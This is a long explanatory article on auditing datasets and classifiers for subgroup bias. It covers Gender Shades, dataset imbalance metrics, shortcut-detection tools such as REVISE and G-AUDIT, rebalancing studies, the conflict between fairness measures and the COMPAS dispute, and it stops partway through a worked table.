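# Subgroup audits for bias in datasets and classifiers: what they reveal and where they mislead

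## What a subgroup audit measures

A subgroup audit checks for bias by splitting a dataset, or a classifier's results, by group and comparing the parts. A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as photographs into male and female faces, or loan applicants into likely and unlikely to repay. A subgroup is any part of the data defined by one or more attributes, such as women, or women over 60. Auditors usually start with protected attributes, such as race and sex, for which law or policy restricts unequal treatment. Disaggregated evaluation means reporting a system's performance separately for each subgroup. The idea is older than machine learning. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration already requires separate clinical trial results by race, gender and age.

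### Gender Shades and its follow-up

The best-known audit of this sort is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Buolamwini and Gebru used portraits of 1,270 members of parliament, taken from the parliamentary websites of Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because their parliaments include many women and their populations lie toward opposite ends of the range of skin color. A dermatologist rated each face on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale of skin types. Buolamwini and Gebru merged types I to III into "lighter" and IV to VI into "darker", partly because a rater judging from a photograph can easily be one step off. They used two gender labels because the products had only two outputs.

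The error rate here is the share of a group's faces that the product misclassified.

| Product (2017) | All faces | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the faces but 61% to 72% of the errors, depending on the product. Splitting the results by one attribute at a time would have shown only part of this disparity. Microsoft's error rate was 10.7% for all women and 12.9% for all darker-skinned people, but 20.8% for darker-skinned women.

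In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) ran the same portraits through the products again in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions, and the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. The gap between the best and worst groups shrank from 20.8 points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not covered, did worse. Their products misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women, respectively, while both had an error rate of 0.0% for lighter-skinned men.

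Public naming may well have made the difference, but nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so we can't know how fast they were improving without the publicity. A product can also improve on one set of portraits without improving elsewhere.

### How an average hides a failing group

Amazon's product had a lower overall error rate in the retest (8.7%) than IBM's had a year earlier (12.1%), but their error rates for darker-skinned women were similar. A buyer who saw only the overall rates would have preferred Amazon's product.

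The reason is arithmetic. The overall error rate is a weighted average:

overall error = sum over groups of (group's share of the test set × group's error rate)

A group that makes up 4% of the test set can add at most 4 percentage points to the overall error rate, even if the classifier gets every one of its members wrong. In an extreme case given by Barocas and colleagues, a system is right about all 90 people in one group and wrong about all 10 in another, and its overall accuracy is still 90%.

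Real test sets can be more lopsided than that. IJB-A, a face benchmark that the US government released in 2015, contained 4.4% darker-skinned women and 59.4% lighter-skinned men. The table below applies the 2017 error rates of Face++ to 1,000 imaginary faces in those proportions, with errors rounded to whole faces. (Actual results on IJB-A would differ, because its photographs are less uniform than parliamentary portraits.)

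| Group | Faces | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 44 | 15 | 65.9% |
| Darker-skinned men | 160 | 1 | 99.4% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 202 | 12 | 94.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 594 | 5 | 99.2% |
| All | 1,000 | 33 | 96.7% |

The same product, with the same error rate for each group, scored 90.0% overall on the parliamentary portraits. The difference of almost seven points comes entirely from who is in the test set.

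### Scores, thresholds and the confusion matrix

Most classifiers compute a score, often between 0 and 1, and use a threshold to turn it into a decision. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues, 2018) reports that the score in IBM's product expressed how likely a face was to be male, and anything under 0.5 counted as female. Moving a threshold changes the decisions some people get, and it can affect some groups more than others.

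How an auditor handles uncertain scores can affect the measured error rate as much as the classifier itself. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own replica of the benchmark, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. They traced the difference to IBM counting only the faces on which its product was more than 99% confident.

Once there are decisions, the auditor compares them with the truth. There are four possible results, and analysts set them out in a two-by-two table, the confusion matrix. One category has to serve as the "positive" one, a word that implies no approval. With "female" as the positive category, Microsoft's results in 2017 looked roughly like this (the counts follow from the published percentages):

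| | Classified as female | Classified as male |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 505 true positives | 61 false negatives |
| Men | 18 false positives | 686 true negatives |

Several rates come out of these four cells:

- The true positive rate is the share of actual positives that the classifier flags, here 505 of 566 women, or 89%.
- The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that it flags by mistake, 18 of 704 men, or 2.6%.
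- The positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that really are positive, 505 of 523, or 97%.
- The base rate is the share of people whose true outcome is positive, whatever the classifier does. It is 44.6% for the whole set and 60% among the Rwandan members.

These names are easy to mix up. The results table in *Gender Shades* swaps the standard labels, listing Microsoft's 89.3% for women as positive predictive value and its 96.5% as true positive rate. The error rates are correct despite the swap.

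An audit builds one such matrix for every subgroup. Gender classification is unusual because gender both defines the group and is what the product predicts. Every darker-skinned woman is an actual positive, so her group can have no false positives. In lending or medicine, the attribute and the outcome are separate, so each group can have cases in all four cells. Base rates also often differ between groups, and these differences give rise to conflicts between fairness measures.

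### The choices in an audit

Barocas and colleagues discuss eleven design decisions, from the purpose of an evaluation to how much of it to publish. A reader can learn much about where a reported gap came from by examining six of them in the following order.

1. Which data to use. Buolamwini and Gebru deliberately picked easy pictures, evenly posed and taken with the subject's cooperation, and expected higher error rates on ordinary ones. Balancing the groups does not settle the matter: *CIFA* (2026), on face analysis, argues that a demographically balanced test set can still miss failures that arise when demographic attributes combine with lighting, pose or background. Exclusions count too. Raji and Buolamwini left out any face that a product failed to detect, and Barocas and colleagues caution that testing only on detected faces conceals disparities in detection.

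2. Which groups to compare, and who decides that a person belongs to one. Buolamwini and Gebru preferred skin type to race because racial categories vary between countries and each covers a wide range of appearances.

3. Which measure to compute. If a face recognition system controls an office door, a false positive lets a stranger in and a false negative locks an employee out. An audit of one kind of error will miss a disparity in the other.

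4. How many cases each group needs. The full set of portraits included about 270 darker-skinned women, but only about eight of them sat in the three European parliaments, too few to support an error rate for Europe alone.

5. How to express the comparison. IBM's 34.7% against 0.3% is a difference of 34.4 points or a ratio of about 116 to 1. For Microsoft no such ratio exists, since its error rate for lighter-skinned men was zero.

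6. What the gap means. Buolamwini and Gebru considered whether poorer photographs from the African parliaments could explain their result, and repeated the analysis on South Africa alone, where the pictures were consistent and skin types varied most. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and nobody else. That is decent evidence against picture quality as the whole explanation, though it leaves the actual cause open. Nor does a gap always point to a defective model: *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) argues that even a model that does as well as possible for every group will generally perform unequally where the groups' data differ.

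A finding of no gap depends on the same choices. *KAISEN* (2026), which examines audits of clinical risk models, gives three possible explanations for a clean result, which looks the same in each case: there is no disparity, the auditor looked at the wrong features, or the subgroup was too small for the test to detect anything.

### Dataset audits, classifier audits and paired tests

Barocas and colleagues avoid the word "audit" because in other industries it means an official examination that has agreed roles and covers procedures and documents as well as outputs. Most researchers use the word more loosely, for work that answers different questions.

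Auditing a dataset requires no classifier. Before testing any product, Buolamwini and Gebru labeled the people in two existing benchmarks and found that 79.6% of those in IJB-A and 86.2% of those in Adience, a 2014 benchmark for gender and age, had lighter skin. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of IJB-A, or 22 people, and 7.4% of Adience. With so few of them, a classifier could fail on darker-skinned women and its overall score on either benchmark would barely change. To find out whether a product does fail, an auditor has to run its classifier and compare the outputs with the correct answers. This does not require access to the classifier's inner workings, which Buolamwini and Gebru did not have.

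A paired test changes one attribute of a case and keeps everything else the same, to see whether the decision changes. Social scientists used paired tests long before machine learning and, confusingly, call them audit studies. *Testing discrimination in practice*, a textbook chapter, describes two famous examples. Ian Ayres and Peter Siegelman sent 38 testers, matched in age, education and dress, to bargain at about 150 car dealerships, and the final offers to Black men were about $1,100 higher than those to white men. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers invented résumés that were identical except for the name, and white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than Black-sounding ones.

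Muthukumar and colleagues at IBM Research applied the same logic to faces. They assembled a near-copy of the parliamentary benchmark, on which IBM's product classified 82.5% of darker-skinned women correctly and at least 98.5% of every other group. Then they digitally lightened the women's skin and left the rest of the picture unchanged. One editing method corrected the classification of only 5 of the 212 darker-skinned women, and another corrected 9. The team concluded that skin tone by itself has a minimal effect. That seems a little strong, because the product had misclassified only about three dozen of these women, so the edits corrected roughly a seventh to a quarter of the errors. Still, most of the errors remained, and something other than skin tone must account for those.

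In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020), Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues generated 1,000 sets of eight artificial faces, varying skin tone, hair length and apparent gender within each set, and had human raters record what they saw. Two classifiers that the group had trained did worst on darker-skinned women when tested on a replica of the parliamentary portraits, in which hair length and skin tone are correlated. On the matched faces, skin tone made a negligible difference, and the classifiers made more errors on women with short hair than on women with long hair.

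The IBM team had also suspected hair, because 29 of the 33 misclassified darker-skinned women in their set had short hair, but they ruled it out when the gap persisted on pictures cropped to exclude hair. The two findings conflict less than they seem to. IBM's product could not handle pictures cropped that tightly, so the team used other classifiers for that test, and testing one classifier on pictures without hair reveals little about how another uses hair. The artificial faces are also flawed, because the image generator tended to add beards when it lengthened men's hair, and earrings when it made a darker-skinned face look female, and the raters had not recorded earrings.

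The 2018 error rates hold whichever feature turns out to be responsible, because they measure how often the classifiers erred on each group. The cause matters more when choosing a fix. An engineer with only the subgroup figures would probably add images of darker-skinned women to the training data, whereas Balakrishnan and colleagues recommend adding short-haired women and long-haired men of all races. Paired tests can miss discrimination that a group comparison would catch. In the résumé experiment, both résumés in each pair had the same neighborhood, so an employer who marks applicants down for where they live would treat them alike. *Testing discrimination in practice* argues that the design probably understates how much irrelevant characteristics affect callbacks for this reason.

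## Checking a dataset for imbalance

Buolamwini and Gebru counted the darker-skinned women in IJB-A and found few, before they had tested any product. An auditor who has only the data can compare each group's size with its share of the population, and compare how often each group has the positive label. The auditor can also look for missing values and for links between group membership and other parts of the record, such as the background of a photograph. These checks take little work, and a team can run them early enough to change what data it collects. It is much less certain that they predict which groups a trained classifier will fail.

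### Group sizes and label rates

The two most common measures are short formulas. Both appear in SageMaker Clarify, bias-checking software from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. Class imbalance compares the sizes of two groups:

class imbalance = (n1 − n2) / (n1 + n2)

Here n1 and n2 are the numbers of people in each group. The result runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means equal sizes. (The name is confusing, because "class" in machine learning usually means an outcome category.) The difference in label proportions compares outcomes:

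difference in label proportions = q1 − q2

Here q1 and q2 are the shares of each group with a positive label. Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 past applicants:

| | Middle-aged | All other ages |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 900 | 100 |
| Approved | 450 | 30 |
| Share approved | 50% | 30% |

Class imbalance is (900 − 100) / 1,000 = 0.8, and the difference in label proportions is 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20.

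Neither number depends on a reference population. If 10% of the lender's future applicants will be outside middle age, the dataset has the right share of them, and class imbalance is still 0.8. If half of the applicants will be, the smaller group has only a fifth of the share it should have. Class imbalance doesn't depend on absolute size either. Groups of 900,000 and 100,000 people would also give 0.8, although 100,000 records might be plenty.

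It is hard to say what the reference should be for photographs. The survey *Representation Bias in Data* (2022) points out that measuring an image collection's bias would require comparing it with the real visual world, and that this comparison would have to use another dataset, which might also be biased.

The 20-point difference in approvals is just as ambiguous, since it could reflect prejudice among past loan officers or a real difference in ability to repay. According to AWS's *Difference in Proportions of Labels (DPL)*, a large value is not always a problem, but a model trained on such data will probably reproduce the difference. A value of zero is weak evidence of fairness if the recorded outcomes are biased.

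AWS's *Pre-training Bias Metrics* lists eight measures, of which only class imbalance concerns group size. The other seven compare labels, and when the outcome is yes or no, six of them can be calculated from the two groups' label proportions alone. In the lending data, those proportions are 50% and 30%, so the difference in label proportions, total variation distance and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov measure all equal 0.20. The seventh, conditional demographic disparity, needs further information because it repeats the comparison within subgroups.

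AWS closed Clarify to new customers on July 30, 2026, but this matters little for these measures. AWS's *Clarify availability change* calls them "standardized arithmetic" and advises customers to compute them with ordinary Python libraries.

### Missing values

Dropping incomplete records can worsen an imbalance, because missing values are rarely spread evenly across groups. Suppose income is missing for 5% of the lender's middle-aged applicants and 30% of the others. Only 7.5% of all records are incomplete, but dropping them leaves 855 middle-aged applicants and 70 others, so the smaller group's share falls from 10% to 7.6%.

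Sometimes records lack the attribute used to define the subgroups. In *Detection and prioritization of COVID-19 infected patients from CXR images*, a study of chest X-rays from several institutions, the image files lacked sex and age for some patients at one institution and for most patients at another. Comparing men with women in that data largely excludes the second institution, along with any peculiarities of its machines and patients.

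### What REVISE finds in image datasets

Counting the pictures of women in a dataset does not show how those pictures differ. *REVISE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes a free tool that takes an image collection, with whatever annotations exist, and computes statistics about the objects, people and places shown. Wang and colleagues ran it on several collections that computer vision researchers commonly use.

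In one of these, COCO, men took up 27% of the image on average and women 14%, and women were farther from the center. The darker a person's skin, the smaller and less central the person tended to be. Adding pictures of women until the counts matched would not correct the size difference between men and women, because each picture of a woman would still give a classifier less detail to learn from. Women also appeared more often indoors, with furniture and kitchen appliances, and men outdoors, with vehicles and sports equipment. A model can learn from this to treat a kitchen as evidence that the person in it is a woman.

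The tool also estimates whether people are using an object or are merely near it:

distance = (distance between the centers of person and object) / √(person's area × object's area)

In the OpenImages dataset, organs (the musical instrument) appeared about equally often with men and with women, but the men were closer to the instrument. Inspection of the images showed that the men were usually playing it, while many of the women were just in the same room.

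Labels can be poor even when the counts look fine. OpenImages contains many people who appear too small for anyone to determine their gender, but annotators labeled 69% of them male. Counts of men and women in that dataset are therefore partly based on guesses. COCO's gender labels came from captions. An image counted as male if a caption contained "man" and none contained "woman".

REVISE compares a dataset with an outside population only for geography. In YFCC100m, a collection of Flickr photographs from 196 countries, the United States had far more images per inhabitant than most countries, and Africa had very few. Wang and colleagues estimate that visitors rather than locals took most of the pictures in about 47% of the countries. Collecting more images from those countries would not necessarily show how people there live.

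REVISE finds patterns but does not determine which are harmful. Wang and colleagues doubt that equal numbers of men and women in every category is always the right goal, because a dataset can depict the world as it is or as its makers think it should be. They also selected the examples above from a larger set of statistically significant results, so they show what the tool can find but not how often its alerts matter. The tool also relies on existing annotations, so it cannot detect patterns involving skin tone unless someone has labeled it.

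### G-AUDIT, the Johns Hopkins and FDA tool

*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes G-AUDIT, a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. It searches medical datasets for shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the data but have nothing to do with the disease. ICT&Health reported on the tool in July 2026 in *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI*.

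The news report gives the example of a set of skin cancer images from two clinics, one of which treated mostly high-risk patients. The clinics used different cameras, and one of them regularly placed rulers in its photographs. A model could learn to associate a camera or a ruler with cancer. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* describes a model that had learned to associate clinicians' ink marks on the skin with malignancy. The model produced 40% more false positives when marks were present.

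G-AUDIT gives every recorded attribute two scores. Utility is the amount that knowing the attribute A reduces uncertainty about the label Y:

utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit for a fair coin toss. In the lending data, knowing an applicant's age group lowers the uncertainty about approval from 0.999 to 0.988 bits, so utility is about 0.011. With the same approval rates and 500 people in each group, it would be 0.030. The same 20-point difference scores almost three times as high when the groups are equal in size, so a low utility score is weak reassurance about a small group. (G-AUDIT also rescales the scores and corrects them for chance, so the published figures are not directly comparable with these.)

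Detectability is how well a model can predict the attribute from the image, text or measurements alone. To measure this, the team splits the data into parts, trains a model on all but one part, tests it on the part left out, and repeats this until every case has a prediction.

A model might guess a patient's age only because it can see the tumor and tumors are more common in old age. The team therefore trains separate models for each diagnosis when the disease affects what the image looks like. It doesn't train separate models for each outcome when the measurements come before the outcome, as when predicting deaths in intensive care, because looking only at patients who died can create a false link. For example, among those patients, the ones without wounds are more likely to have had a serious disease, even if wounds and disease are unrelated in general.

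Attributes that score high on both measures are possible sources of bias. A real symptom would also score high on both, so someone with medical knowledge has to judge which attributes are symptoms.

Drenkow and colleagues tested the method on three datasets. The largest-scale image test used ISIC 2019, a set of 25,331 skin images, with the task of separating malignant from benign lesions:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
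|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin color | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The top three attributes have nothing to do with the patient. The team had resized every image to the same dimensions, but a model could still predict the original dimensions, perhaps because they correlated with particular cameras or clinics. The zero for skin color means that skin color gave practically no clue to the diagnosis in this dataset. The dataset could still have too few dark-skinned patients, and a classifier could still work less well for them. The team also excluded images with any missing attribute, which can alter the mix of patients.

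The second dataset consisted of 5,201 passages from medical records, which annotators had labeled for stigmatizing language about patients. In two of three tasks, the clinical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex. But specialty was linked to both, since all the obstetrics patients were female and about 95% of the pediatrics patients were Black. A model that relies on specialty could therefore still treat groups unequally.

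The third dataset held 34,386 intensive care records. Many of the most detectable potential shortcuts were missing values. A missing temperature, for instance, appeared as a negative number, which any model can detect. Whether a hospital measures something can depend on its routines or on how ill a patient seems, so a missing value may carry information about either.

To estimate how much damage a shortcut could do, the team added an artificial one, such as a watermark, and varied how closely it agreed with the correct label. They then tested the trained model on data where the shortcut pointed to the wrong label. When the shortcut's utility was similar to that of the real attributes, AUC fell by up to about 0.2. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, and 0.5 is guessing. This is a worst case, with a perfectly visible shortcut and a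 reversed relationship, so real attributes may do less harm. *Data AUDIT* (2023), which introduced the earlier version of the method, provides some evidence that the two scores identify real risks. It used results from hundreds of trained models and reports that the method reliably identified nearly imperceptible artifacts that cause bias.

The attributes in the skin test did not include rulers. G-AUDIT could flag a ruler directly only if somebody had first recorded which photographs contained one.

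### Does imbalance predict unequal performance?

AWS's *Class Imbalance (CI)* (2026) warns that values near −1 or 1 carry a substantial risk of biased predictions. This is plausible because training usually minimizes the average error, so in the lending data the group of 900 has nine times the weight of the group of 100. Training will favor the rule that suits the larger group if the two groups need different rules, but the imbalance may do no harm if one rule serves both.

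Early experiments showed that an imbalanced dataset can bias a classifier, but that balancing it may not be enough. Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020), in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, trained chest X-ray classifiers on data with different proportions of men and women. The classifiers performed worse for whichever sex was under-represented. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2018) found that models trained on everyday photographs still exaggerated the association between labels and gender, even when every label occurred equally often with men and with women. Balancing the labels doesn't remove gendered features of the pictures that nobody has labeled.

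Later work has made the X-ray finding look less general. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) cite two studies of medical images in which performance on female patients stayed the same or fell as their share of the training data rose. They then ran a broader test on X-rays, skin images, online comments and colored handwritten digits. For each attribute, they made 11 training sets of equal size, raising one group's share from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps.

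The results varied widely. A skin lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if its training set contained none from that source. In the chest X-ray data, changing the proportions of age groups made no difference. A group's initial share also didn't predict whether the model would do better on that group when trained on more of its data. X-ray patients with support devices made up less than 20% of the original data, so an auditor counting group sizes would have flagged them as at risk, but training on more of them didn't improve the model's performance on them.

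Alloula and colleagues started each time from a model already trained on a random sample of the original data, and varied the proportions only in a second round of training. Even a group with a 0% share in that round had therefore appeared in the model's earlier training data. This makes the experiment less informative about leaving a group out from the start than about adjusting an existing model, which is how many teams work.

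Alloula and colleagues propose that the effect of a dataset's group mix depends on how the model represents the groups internally. A neural network converts each image into a list of numbers, and its last layer draws a boundary between positive and negative cases. If X-rays of older and younger patients with the same diagnosis produce similar numbers, a boundary learned from one group will also work for the other; otherwise, the model needs examples of both. Alloula and colleagues prove a version of this for when only the last layer changes: if the two groups' representations nearly coincide for each label, changing the mix can have little effect on one group's accuracy in particular. In their experiments, groups that were farther apart tended to be more sensitive to the mix. An auditor could use this to decide where more data is worth collecting, but doing so requires a trained model, so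 it is no longer a check of the dataset alone.

Extra data often comes from a different source, which can make its effect on each group hard to predict. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) used intensive care records from 12 US hospitals. They trained models on 1,000 patients from one hospital, tested them on 400, and then added up to 1,000 patients from another. At one hospital, extra data from any source raised accuracy overall and for white and Black patients, but lowered it for patients whose ethnicity was recorded as "Other". Across hospitals, having more patients from a group, or a larger share of them, did not reliably improve accuracy for that group. Nor did choosing the hospital whose patients looked most similar.

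The tests behind these null results could easily have missed a modest benefit, even though the team repeated them on five splits of the data. In a test set of 400, a group that makes up 5% of patients has 20 members, so a single patient changes the group's accuracy by five points.

A group's accuracy did track the difference between the share of its patients that the model flagged and the share that had the outcome. Part of that correlation is arithmetic, since this difference cannot exceed the group's error rate, but it shows how group size and label rates interact. Suppose a model approves 48% of both groups in the lending data, which matches the overall rate. It must then disagree with the recorded decision for at least 18% of the smaller group and at least 2% of the larger one. A small group whose label rate is far from the average therefore deserves more concern than a small group with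 the usual rate. Tan and colleagues got the best results by combining extra data with a post-training correction of the model's scores.

Rebalancing can still work very well, particularly when it breaks a misleading link between the label and the background. In the Waterbirds benchmark dataset, most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, so a model can do well on average by using the background. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) used a program to guess which training images went against this pattern and give them more weight. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, while accuracy on the majority groups fell by one or two points. This was a single run on one dataset, whose defect is the kind that rebalancing should fix. Equalizing the numbers of men and women in a set of X-rays is different because it may leave the association between sex and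 diagnosis unchanged.

A team can balance a dataset by discarding examples from the larger groups, repeating examples from the smaller ones, or giving the smaller ones more weight during training. All three methods produce the same nominal balance, but in tests on Waterbirds and a set of celebrity faces, *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found that the choice of method greatly affected accuracy for the worst-performing group, while average accuracy barely changed.

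## The fairness measures and why they conflict

Before comparing a classifier's results across groups, an auditor must decide which results should be equal. Researchers have proposed dozens of criteria, which *Classification*, a textbook chapter, reduces to three basic requirements: equal rates of positive decisions, equal error rates, and scores that mean the same thing in every group. A classifier usually can't meet more than one of these when base rates differ between groups.

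### Six common measures

In the formulas below, D = 1 is a positive decision, Y = 1 is a positive true outcome, S is the score, and A and B are two groups. TPR, FPR and PPV stand for true positive rate, false positive rate and positive predictive value.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity (difference) | P(D = 1 given A) − P(D = 1 given B) = 0 | Both groups get positive decisions at the same rate |
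| Demographic parity (ratio) | P(D = 1 given A) / P(D = 1 given B) = 1 | The same requirement, as a ratio |
| Equal opportunity | TPR(A) = TPR(B) | Actual positives have the same chance of a positive decision in both groups |
| Equalized odds | TPR(A) = TPR(B) and FPR(A) = FPR(B) | Actual negatives do too |
| Predictive parity | PPV(A) = PPV(B) | Positive decisions are correct equally often |
| Calibration by group | P(Y = 1 given S = s and A) = P(Y = 1 given S = s and B) = s | Of the people who score 0.7, 70% are actual positives in each group |
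| Worst-group performance | min(accuracy(A), accuracy(B)) | The result for whichever group fares worst; higher is better |

Demographic parity suits people who think that every group has an equal claim to jobs or loans. An auditor can also check it without knowing anyone's true outcome, which is why many legal and professional frameworks use it, according to *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026). The four-fifths rule in US hiring is a version of demographic parity expressed as a ratio. *Classification* describes how an employer could satisfy demographic parity unjustly by hiring from two groups at the same rate but choosing carefully in one and carelessly in the other. The carelessly chosen hires would perform worse and give their group a bad record. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, note that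 this can happen without malice if there is little training data on one group. They also object that if groups repay loans at different rates, even a lender with perfect foresight could not satisfy demographic parity by approving exactly the people who will repay.

Hardt and colleagues proposed equal opportunity and equalized odds instead. Equal opportunity protects applicants who would repay but doesn't constrain how a lender treats those who wouldn't, so a lender could satisfy it while pressing unaffordable loans on one group. Equalized odds prevents this by also requiring equal false positive rates across groups. That requirement also matters to defendants who won't reoffend and don't want a court to treat them as dangerous. But a court that jailed everyone would still satisfy equalized odds, because its true and false positive rates would both be 100% for every group.

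Predictive parity matters to a judge or loan officer who must act on a classifier's output. Suppose two groups each contain 500 people who would repay a loan. In group A, a lender approves 400 of them, along with 100 people who default. In group B, the lender approves 40 of them, along with 10 who default. PPV is 80% in both groups, but a creditworthy applicant has an 80% chance of getting a loan in group A and an 8% chance in group B.

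Calibration by group matters to anyone who reads scores as probabilities. A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity. If everyone above the threshold scores 0.9 in one group and 0.6 in the other, PPV is 90% in the first group and 60% in the second. A lender can also keep its scores calibrated while deliberately ignoring useful information. If 60% of a group repay, the lender could give every member a score of 0.6 and refuse them all because its threshold is 0.7, although checking their incomes might have shown that half of them had a 90% chance of repaying. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) relates this kind of manipulation to redlining, the historical practice of denying credit to whole neighborhoods. Calibration is also not good evidence that a developer took care over fairness. In *Classification*, an ordinary model that predicted income from US census data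 was close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes, with no adjustment.

A developer can't improve worst-group performance by making results worse for the better-served group. But the measure can improve even as the gap between groups widens, as when one group's accuracy rises from 70% to 71% and the other's from 80% to 99%. Accuracy also counts all errors equally, so two groups can have similar accuracy while one suffers mostly false positives and the other mostly false negatives, which is roughly what happened with COMPAS.

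### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores US defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of committing another crime. Its maker, Northpointe (now Equivant), labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. In *Machine Bias* (2016), an investigation for the news organization ProPublica, Angwin, Larson and colleagues reported that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Their article opened by comparing two defendants. An 18-year-old Black woman who had taken a child's bicycle and scooter scored 8, while a 41-year-old white man with armed robbery convictions who had shoplifted tools scored 3. Two years later, the woman had no new charges and the man was in prison for a new crime.

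One pair of cases proves little, but the journalists had also obtained the scores of everyone Broward County, Florida, assessed in 2013 and 2014. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how they matched the pretrial scores to criminal records and looked for a new arrest within two years, which is an imperfect measure of new crime. They counted both medium and high scores as "higher risk" because Northpointe's guide says supervision agencies take more interest in these than in low scores. The counts below are ProPublica's, and the percentages are calculated from them.

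| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Higher risk, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% |
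| Accuracy | 63.8% | 67.0% |

ProPublica emphasized the error rates. Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated higher risk. Among people with a new arrest, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have been rated low risk.

Northpointe replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity, since a higher-risk rating was correct about equally often for Black and white defendants. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) confirmed this for every cutoff of 4 or higher and also found the scores roughly calibrated. The small departures from parity were in the opposite direction from the bias ProPublica alleged, since Black defendants were rearrested slightly more often than white defendants with the same rating, including among those rated low-risk (35.0% against 28.8%).

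Both sides' figures are therefore correct. ProPublica's figures show that mistaken higher-risk ratings fell disproportionately on Black defendants, but they don't show that COMPAS rated Black defendants above white defendants who were equally likely to have a new arrest. Northpointe's figures show that a judge could read a rating in much the same way for either group, but not that using it would have fair consequences.

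Chouldechova worked out those consequences for a simple policy that gives people rated as higher risk a longer penalty. Among people who do not reoffend, the groups' average penalties differ by the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If the rating added 100 days in jail, Black defendants with no new arrest would serve about 21 days more on average than white defendants with no new arrest. The same gap could be an advantage for the Black defendants if the rating brought help instead of jail time.

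Northpointe also accused ProPublica of ignoring base rates. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* gave two answers. The first was a regression in which Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants of the same sex, age, criminal history and later arrest record. Because the regression holds the later record constant, it is a finer comparison of error rates. Differing base rates could therefore still produce a gap if they persist among people of similar age and history. The second was the likelihood ratio (TPR / FPR), which was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. ProPublica took this to mean that higher-scoring white defendants were more likely to reoffend than higher-scoring Black defendants, but by its own counts 59.1% of the white defendants and 63.0% of the Black defendants in that group reoffended. A likelihood ratio measures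 how far a rating raises the odds of reoffending above the group's starting odds, which were lower for white defendants.

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an error that both sides had missed. ProPublica had dropped people with less than two years of follow-up unless they had a new arrest, which wrongly left 998 people in the data. Removing them lowers the base rates to 43% for Black defendants and 30% for white defendants, and PPV to 55% and 49%. The false positive rates stay the same because they depend only on people with no new arrest, and the false negative rates barely change. ProPublica's racial gap therefore remains after the correction, but the share of all higher-risk ratings that were wrong rises from 39% to 48%.

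### Why both sides' measures could not hold

The conflict follows from how the rates relate to one another. Take a group of N people with base rate p. It contains p × N actual positives, and the classifier correctly flags TPR × p × N of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the number of actual negatives, (1 − p) × N, gives the false positive rate:

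FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

This holds for any classifier that gets at least one flag right. Suppose that PPV and TPR are both 0.8 in two groups of 1,000 people:

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
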